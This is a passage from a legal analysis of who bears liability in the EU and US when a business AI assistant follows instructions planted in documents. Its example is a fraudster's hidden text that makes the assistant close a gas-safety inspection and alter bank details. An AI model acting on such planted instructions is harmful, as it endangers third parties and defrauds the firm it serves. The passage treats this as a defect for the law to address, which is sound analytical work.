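A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, and is still within the manufacturer's control. A developer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud assistant normally means until it closes the service. If fraudsters find a new way to hide instructions in documents and the developer has done nothing about it months later, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the assistant was safe when the firm bought it.

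Article 11 also protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew. For software, this test covers the whole period in which the developer keeps control of the product, so the defence weakens as researchers publish more attacks.

The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and prompt injection was public knowledge long before December 2026. A developer can't rely on the defence just because nobody knows how to eliminate the problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted the earlier law this way in 1995, after a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that it could not have found the crack, but the court rejected the defence because bottlers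 already knew that such cracks occurred. A developer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the particular weakness, perhaps because the attack used a new technique.

Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, and that Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

The tenant can also sue the model supplier, because article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Each can owe the tenant the whole sum. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. It would use this defence if the assistant let outside text close safety inspections. The defence is much weaker if the complaint is that the model follows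 instructions in planted text too readily. If the developer is based outside the EU, the tenant can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

### The fraudster, the clerk and the contract

Under Article 13, once the tenant has shown that a defect helped to cause the injury, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The developer therefore cannot rely on the argument, available in negligence, that the fraudster's crime broke the chain of causation. The European Union's example, in recital 55, is a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which fairly describes the fraudster.

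The clerk is also a third party. The tenant did not employ the clerk and is not responsible for the clerk's work, so the careless approval of the 140 edits does not reduce the 200,000 euros. The firm's loose permissions don't reduce it either. The developer has to pay the tenant in full and can then try to recover part of the money from the firm under national law.

Under article 13, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award. A tenant who had ignored a gas alarm might receive less. If the clerk lived in one of the firm's flats and was the person poisoned, the developer could cite the clerk's approval of the false entry. It could probably do the same if the victim was a self-employed property manager who employed the clerk, because the manager would be responsible for the clerk.

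A developer in the original case therefore has to bring up the approval earlier, when the court decides whether the assistant was defective. It would argue that it designed the product for a person to review each batch, and that the assistant and the reviewer together provide the safety the public can expect. A court that accepted this argument would find no defect and never reach article 13. Whether the court should accept it depends on how many false edits a reviewer can realistically catch, since the court has to consider how people will foreseeably use the product.

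Article 15 prevents both contracts and national law from limiting the developer's liability to the tenant. The firm's contract caps what the firm can recover at 60,000 euros, but the developer could owe the tenant 200,000 euros, more than three times what the firm pays it in a year. The tenant has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who could be liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

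### When the deploying firm is a manufacturer

Article 4's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or has somebody else design it. If the property firm builds its own assistant on a supplier's model, it is therefore that assistant's manufacturer. Coding tools have made this a realistic option for small firms. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, describes making tools with Claude Code and preparing a first app for other users, and argues that the new directive matters more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that build software.

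A firm can also become a manufacturer by putting its name on someone else's product and presenting itself as the maker. A property manager runs this risk if it offers tenants a repair assistant under its own brand, with no sign of the real developer.

Article 8 extends liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

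Choosing among the developer's settings would rarely count as substantially modifying the assistant. The firm would come closer if it wrote its own connection between a general office assistant and the register of boiler inspections, so that a tool for drafting letters could close safety checks. It would be hard to argue that the developer controlled that connection, because under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible. The firm must also put the modified assistant into service or supply it to others. Internal use is probably enough, since recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as a new one, but the point is unsettled.

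The tenant already had a good negligence claim against the firm. If the firm is a manufacturer, it can no longer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. A firm that only modified the assistant can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect.

### Assistants already on the market

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so a tenant injured in 2027 by an assistant from 2025 may have to argue about whether software was a product under the old law.

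The date a product was placed on the market is harder to establish for cloud software than for a kettle, which is made and sold once. If a developer launched its assistant in 2025 and the property firm subscribed in January 2027, thousands of customers would already have been using it. The directive defines placing on the market as the first time a supplier makes a product available in the EU, but it doesn't explain whether each new subscription is a separate product.

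Updates will often make this question less important. Under recital 40, when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as newly available from that moment. Suppose the assistant could only summarise documents in 2025, and an update in February 2027 lets it edit records. If the original risk assessment did not foresee this change, the new rules should apply from February 2027, because the assistant has a new function and a new way to cause harm. A new ten-year period would also begin then. A routine security patch would change neither date. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a difficult case, because the assistant's purpose may stay the same while its resistance to planted text gets better or worse.

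### National laws

In August 2026, less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their legislation. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a parliamentary notice, gave 8 October as the date of the vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed and takes effect on 9 December. Other countries will be late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee supported a bill that would apply only from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put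 a bill before parliament.

A delay matters to the tenant because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that has missed the deadline, the tenant would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of the national law allows. If that failed, the tenant could try to claim compensation from the state for the delay, a right that the EU's Court of Justice recognised in *Francovich* (1991).

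*Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS, explains that Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive despite being outside the EU. The rest of the United Kingdom still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over reviving such rules.

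### Whether American courts treat software as a product

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made much of it. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product under this law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. The judge refused to dismiss the product liability claims. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. This resembles the European distinction between software and information,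 and the tenant's complaint about a missing safeguard would count as a claim about the product.

*Garcia* was a preliminary ruling, so the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. According to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, leaving the wider legal questions largely unresolved.

Courts in social media cases have disagreed about whether product liability applies. McGuireWoods describes a March 2025 ruling in which a federal court in California decided product status by how a platform's features functioned rather than whether they were tangible. In parallel state litigation, a California judge rejected the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claims to continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that a jury in that litigation found Meta and YouTube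 negligent in March 2026. A tenant suing in California would be wise to plead both product liability and negligence.

In the suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A San Francisco judge is handling a group of cases that allege ChatGPT guided people to harm or kill themselves. As of August 2026, he had only just approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). All these cases involve chatbots that individuals use directly. A developer that adapts an assistant for each business customer has a better argument that it sells a service rather than a product.

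### Safer designs and warnings in American law

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* divides American product liability claims into manufacturing defects, defective designs and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a loose bolt in one car. An assistant that follows planted instructions usually hasn't departed from its intended design, so the tenant would have to argue that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate.

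Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The National Law Review expects AI developers to argue that this test does not suit language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to specific programming. McGuireWoods also asks whether a "safer" algorithm is merely a less effective one.

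Both objections apply mainly to the model. The tenant can propose an alternative that uses ordinary software, such as a rule that the assistant can't close a safety inspection until a person has opened that entry and confirmed it. An engineer can explain how the rule works, and the court can see how much time it would add. California's test is even more favourable to the tenant. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

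A claim for failure to warn looks weaker, since OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly acknowledged that prompt injection remains unsolved. The tenant would need to find a more specific omission, such as a developer knowing that attachments could make the assistant close safety jobs but telling customers only that its outputs might be inaccurate. The tenant would also have to show that the firm would have acted on a better warning. McGuireWoods thinks that because software companies update their products continuously, courts could require them to keep warning customers after the sale as evidence of harm accumulates.

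Outsiders can generally bring these claims. California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that swerved into oncoming traffic. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers a recent example, a family's suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

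The clerk's approval could help the developer more in the United States than in the EU. In many states, a jury can divide the fault among several parties, and a defendant may have to pay only its own share. If a jury put 30% of the blame on the firm because of the clerk's approval, the developer could owe the tenant 140,000 euros for the injury instead of 200,000. Under the European directive, it would still owe the tenant the full amount.

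The property firm would gain little by suing in America, where courts also generally refuse to apply strict liability to pure economic loss. The US Supreme Court explained why in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves. It limited the buyers to the remedies in their contracts. The property firm would likewise be limited by the developer's terms and the cap.

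### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds. A business that uses an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, much as it could be under the European directive.

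The bill is still a proposal. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to cyberattacks by AI agents. For now, an American tenant's chance of recovering from the developer without proving negligence depends on which state's law applies and whether that state's courts follow *Garcia*.

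## What AI and cybersecurity regulation requires of each party

The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that sell and use AI systems, but it gives the poisoned tenant no right to compensation. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. The authority can investigate, order changes and impose fines, which go to the state. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, doesn't compensate victims either. The GDPR, unusually, provides for both fines and damages.

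A regulatory breach can still help a victim who sues on other grounds. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself, so nobody had to prove that a reasonable driver would have carried lights. California presumes negligence from such a breach but lets the defendant rebut the presumption. Under section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code, anyone who carelessly breaks a statute meant to protect others owes damages, which can include pure economic loss. In European product liability cases, breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead the court to presume that the product was defective.

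The rule must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and the sea washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the English court rejected the claim because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The tenant could therefore rely on a breach more easily than the property firm, which would have to persuade a court that the Act also protects companies from financial loss.

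### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The Act divides most duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider is roughly the developer, the company that supplies an AI system under its own name. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a provider that sells in the EU to comply wherever it is based. The deployer, here the property firm, uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The clerk is normally neither, because the clerk uses the assistant under the firm's authority.

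The Act's most demanding duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. If the property firm's assistant were one, article 15 would require the developer to make it "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. A fraudster who plants text in a contractor's document is making such an attempt. The list of attacks on the European Commission's *Article 15* page includes inputs designed to make a model err, though the page does not name prompt injection.

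Article 15 requires the developer's measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so one successful injection would not prove a breach. The article sets no acceptable rate of successful attacks and leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both this article and article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

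Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, override or reverse its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. A provider would struggle to defend a screen with 140 edits in one list and a single approval button. Experiments are needed to judge whether better screens make reviewers reliable.

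The firm's duties would come from article 26. It would have to follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it gave oversight to an untrained clerk who had no power to hold back a batch, the firm would be in breach. If it had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, which could later help the tenant prove what happened.

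Fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A property manager with a turnover of 3 million euros would risk a fine of at most 90,000 euros, less than half the tenant's damages.

### Why most office assistants fall outside the high-risk rules

A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assessing a person's credit. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, most AI systems pose limited risk or none.

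An assistant that updates contractor records fits neither description. The tenant's lawyer could point out that the regulated products include gas appliances and the sensitive uses include safety components in the supply of gas and heating. But the assistant is not part of the boiler, and keeping a repair register for rented flats is very different from operating a gas network.

A recent amendment has weakened the lawyer's argument. Under recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. Systems meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. The amended definition still covers a component whose failure endangers people, but only if the component is part of a product or system that the high-risk rules cover. Classification therefore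 depends mostly on what the provider built the assistant for and little on the access the firm later gives it, although that access allowed a planted sentence to close a boiler inspection.

The firm can change the assistant's classification by using it for a different purpose. If it used the assistant to assess whether rental applicants could pay, it would be using a general tool for a purpose listed as high-risk. Under article 25, the firm would then become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in articles 14 and 15. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

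The original developer must then cooperate and share technical information, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers have a strong incentive to include that restriction in their terms. A small property manager would then be left responsible for how well a language model resists attacks, even though it did not train the model and probably cannot test it.

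None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards explaining how to comply and the setting up of national authorities were late. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type went on sale, so a customer who subscribes later can still receive an exempt system. A cloud assistant may not stay exempt for long if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months, although the developer could argue that a new model in the same product is not a significant design change.

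### Duties that already apply to ordinary assistants

The developer and the firm must both take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. These measures must take account of each person's training and the setting in which they use the system. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the new article 4, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

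Even the weaker version is of some use to the tenant in the property-firm case. A firm that let a clerk approve changes to bank details and safety records without telling the clerk about planted instructions would struggle to show that it had taken suitable measures. The tenant could cite that failure as evidence of carelessness. The firm would answer that a trained clerk might also have missed one line among 140, which is a good argument against causation.

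The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, although other duties were postponed. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark generated content so that software can detect it, though systems on sale before August had until 2 December to comply. Such a mark would not have helped the clerk, who already knew that the assistant had prepared the edits and needed to know which were false.

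Companies that supply general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025. They must tell developers who build on their models what the models can and cannot do. A small developer needs this information to judge how far it can trust the model with a stranger's document. For the most powerful models, article 55 also requires suppliers to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

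In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute explains that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model suppliers' duties since 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, the Commission began asking companies about their safety practices. Uuk cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those asked. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

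With a few exceptions, the AI Office also supervises assistants whose provider made the underlying model, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A national authority supervises the smaller developer that builds on another company's model, and it supervises the property firm in either case. The AI Office can order a company to preserve documents and can issue a formal decision that the company broke the Act, which would help a victim such as the tenant. The evidence behind the decision may be harder to get, because the office can use what it collects under its investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act. The tenant would need a court to order the developer to disclose the same material.

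### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of software makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), deals mainly with security. It applies to makers, importers and distributors of "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. The property firm has no duties under it as a buyer.

A manufacturer must assess its product's cybersecurity risks and design the product to address them. It may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must protect data against changes the user has not authorised and record relevant activity, such as changes to data. The manufacturer must keep fixing vulnerabilities for a minimum of five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. It must also keep testing the product, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)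 explains that repeating the same tests is not enough if new threats have appeared.

Taken literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities might keep every assistant built on a language model off the market, since every such model is open to prompt injection. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 points to a more workable reading. As Orrick summarises it, nobody can remove cybersecurity risk entirely, but a manufacturer must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If the available measures can't do that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

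For the property firm's assistant, this could mean removing its ability to change bank details based on an outside document. The threshold does not depend on the manufacturer's risk tolerance or its costs, although costs do count under the Hand test.

The regulation covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, so some assistants fall outside it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance includes installed apps and browser extensions but excludes web applications that people use only through a browser, unless they support the functions of a covered product. A coding assistant that programmers install as an extension, like Amazon Q Developer, is therefore covered if its maker sells it commercially, but an office assistant that exists only as a website generally is not.

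Remote processing counts as part of a product, such as an installed app, if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If one company makes both a desktop assistant and the model behind it, the rules probably cover the servers that run the model. If a small developer's desktop app sends text to another company's general model service, the rules probably don't cover that service, because the other company designed it independently. The developer would still have to account for the model's weaknesses when assessing its own product.

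A separate law for online services, the NIS 2 Directive, requires cloud providers of medium size or larger to manage security risks and report significant incidents. A developer with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in turnover may fall outside both laws if its assistant runs only in a browser, even if customers store their supplier files with it.

### Reporting attacks since September 2026

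Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties also cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

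If a developer learned at nine on a Monday morning that fraudsters were using hidden text to change account numbers, it would have to send an early warning by nine on Tuesday morning and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday morning. The final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Prompt injection has no complete fix, but a new confirmation step would be a mitigating measure. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

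Developers could disagree about what they have to report. A weakness shared by all language models is hard to call a vulnerability in one product, but a hidden instruction that reliably makes a particular assistant change account numbers is a much clearer case. Addleshaw Goddard says a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September. A manufacturer has to report a weakness in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

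The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which might give the property firm time to switch off automatic edits. A report is also evidence that the developer knew of the attack by a certain date. A developer that then left the product unchanged for three months would struggle to argue in court that the tenant's injury was unforeseeable.

Recital 31 of the regulation refers victims seeking compensation to the new Product Liability Directive, under which the tenant can claim but the firm cannot.

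### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over reviving it

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI and must prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

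The incidents of 2026 reopened the question. On 22 October the European Parliament debated a global framework for AI, and the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back, according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

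Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had argued at a Dublin summit the week before that the Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. But Uuk lists Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's group, among those who see gaps in the law, and Voss has also criticised how the Commission enforces the Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

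Kokalari's argument does not address compensation for victims. The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it has no provision for paying the people it fails to protect, and its strictest duties won't cover most office assistants even after 2027. Van Sparrentak's comparison also needs a qualification, because the new product liability rules already treat an AI system that injures someone much like a faulty charger. However, those rules barely cover a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has sold it.

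Reviving the 2022 text would help the property firm only a little. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have let companies claim. But for an assistant that is not high-risk, the presumption of causation applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove, and the disclosure rule did not apply. National law would still have decided whether a careless developer is liable for pure economic loss, such as the firm's 400,000 euros. The proposal would not have changed contract claims either.

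Members of Parliament can ask for a new proposal, but only the Commission can make one.

### Colorado's law and the proposals in the US Senate

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an article on how mock jurors assign blame for AI, describes the new law's rule on dividing fault. The rule applies to lawsuits under the state's discrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced, and it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative contribution.

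If planted text caused a landlord's assistant to reject applicants of one religion, for example, a court could compare the developer's weak safeguards with the landlord's failure to check a sudden run of refusals. A developer found 30% at fault would answer for that share and could not avoid it by arguing that the landlord made the final decision. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy also allows such comparisons but does not prescribe how to divide the fault.

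The Colorado rule would not help the poisoned tenant, whose claim does not involve discrimination. It may still appeal to legislators elsewhere because it divides fault between developers and deployers based on what each company did, without a presumption that the last person to use the system is responsible. A clerk who merely approves an employer's edits would not ordinarily be a developer or a deployer.

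U.S. senators from both parties pushed in the autumn of 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360. Their proposal has not become law.

Any bill that follows should define "users" carefully. The word could cover only people who deliberately misuse a model, or it could include the property firm and even the clerk. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and neither the firm nor the clerk wanted or knew about the false edits. A bill that punished ordinary carelessness would expose the clerk, who has the least control over the assistant, to a sentence that no employer could serve for them.

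### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises companies on using AI systems that plan and act with some independence. Companies are not legally required to follow it, but they remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

The framework assigns responsibilities by role. Senior managers decide what the company will use agents for and set limits on that use. Technical and security teams test the agents, restrict their access and monitor them. Companies should settle responsibilities with outside model developers and agent providers, including in their contracts. Users need to know what an agent can do and when to step in, and companies should train them.

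The framework recommends human approval for important or irreversible actions. It warns that reviewers may come to trust an agent too readily, and advises companies to check whether their oversight remains effective. In the property firm, a manager would therefore have to decide whether the assistant may ever enter a new account number because of a contractor's document, and a technician would have to set the assistant's permissions to enforce that decision. The clerk who reviews exceptions would need enough training and information to judge them.

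A court could consult the framework when deciding what reasonable care requires, as it might consult guidance from OWASP or NIST. The firm could cite the framework as proof of good practice only if it had followed the advice on permissions and training as well as approval, since an approval button alone would satisfy very little of it.

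## How a loss is divided, recovered and insured

The tenant may have good claims against several parties for the same 200,000 euros, so a court also has to decide how much each of them pays. Under comparative fault, the judge or jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the fault. If the victim was careless too, the court deducts the victim's percentage from the award. A few American states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing. Many others deny compensation only if the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

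Suppose a court assigns 30% of the fault for a 200,000-euro loss to the developer, 60% to the firm and 10% to the clerk. An employer is liable for its employee's whole share, so the firm's total becomes 70%. The developer then owes 60,000 euros and the firm owes 140,000.

Adding the clerk's share of the fault to the firm's can also make the firm liable for the whole loss. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. In that state, a defendant with at least 60% of the fault can owe the victim all of the damages. The court added the two shares, which put the employer above that threshold at 64%.

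### What the tenant collects if the firm is insolvent

If both companies can pay, the tenant receives 200,000 euros under any of these rules. The choice of rule matters when the firm is bankrupt and uninsured. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the tenant collects 60,000 euros from the developer. The clerk may also owe 20,000 euros personally, but few clerks could pay it. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the tenant the full 200,000 euros.

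Some states have chosen a rule in between. One version imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault. Another divides the insolvent party's share among everyone else, including a careless victim, in proportion to their fault. The table shows what the tenant would collect from the developer under each rule. In the last column, the tenant ignored a gas alarm and bears 10% of the fault, which leaves 60% for the firm and the clerk together.

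| Rule | Tenant blameless | Tenant 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several only above half of the fault | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Insolvent share spread in proportion | €200,000 | €150,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €200,000 | €180,000 |

California divides the damages by type instead. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If the tenant's medical bills and lost wages came to 120,000 euros and the remaining 80,000 were for pain, the developer would owe the full 120,000 plus 30% of the 80,000, or 144,000 euros.

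European tenants usually do better. Under German law, everyone responsible for the same injury is jointly and severally liable, and the same is generally true under English law. Article 12 of the Product Liability Directive also makes the developer and the model supplier jointly and severally liable.

These percentages leave out the fraudster. If the jury could assign half of the fault to the absent fraudster, the other shares would halve. Under several liability, the tenant would then collect 100,000 euros from the two companies, or 30,000 if the firm were insolvent. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury put 75% of the fault on a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar and 20% on the bar, so the bar had to pay only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering.

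The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends the opposite rule, under which a party that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. This rule is much better for prompt injection, because the missing safeguard was supposed to stop people like the fraudster. The developer could still object that this fraudster wanted money and never intended to poison anyone.

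### Recourse and the customer's indemnity

A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others. This is called contribution, though European lawyers more often call it recourse. A developer that has paid the tenant 200,000 euros when its own share was 60,000 can claim the other 140,000 from the firm. If the firm is insolvent, the developer ranks with the firm's other unsecured creditors and may get almost nothing. Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk of the firm's insolvency from the tenant to the developer.

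Conversely, if the tenant collects everything from the firm, the firm can claim the developer's 60,000-euro share, which happens to equal the liability cap in the firm's contract. If the firm has already recovered 60,000 euros for its own losses, the developer will argue that the cap leaves nothing more to pay. In Britain, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows an express contract term to restrict contribution, so the firm would have to argue that a general cap was not clear enough to do so.

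The firm's indemnity to the developer can change the result even more. Suppose the tenant collects 60,000 euros from the developer and 140,000 from the firm. If a court accepts that the planted text counts as an input under the firm's uncapped indemnity, the firm must reimburse the developer for the 60,000 euros and its legal costs. The firm then pays for the whole injury, although the court found the developer 30% at fault.

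The firm should try to exclude the developer's own negligence from the indemnity before signing. Otherwise the developer has little financial reason to fix a weakness, since its customers pay for the resulting losses.

The indemnity does not reduce what the developer owes the tenant, and it is worth little if the firm is insolvent. A developer that sells mainly to small companies would be unwise to rely on indemnities, particularly if one attack hits many customers at once.

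A developer that has paid the tenant may also seek recourse against its model supplier. Article 12 of the directive upholds an agreement to waive recourse when the supplier of the defective software is a small enterprise. The major model suppliers are too large to qualify, so national law decides whether their liability caps limit such a claim.

### How mock jurors reassigned the AI's blame

This arithmetic starts with percentages that a jury may have to choose, and some jurors will want to blame the AI. For an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In the data-loss case, an AI system deleted files from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups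 and labels.

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned about rules such as joint and several liability and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay. The researchers call the company the "deployer", but its role is closer to that of the developer in the property-firm case.

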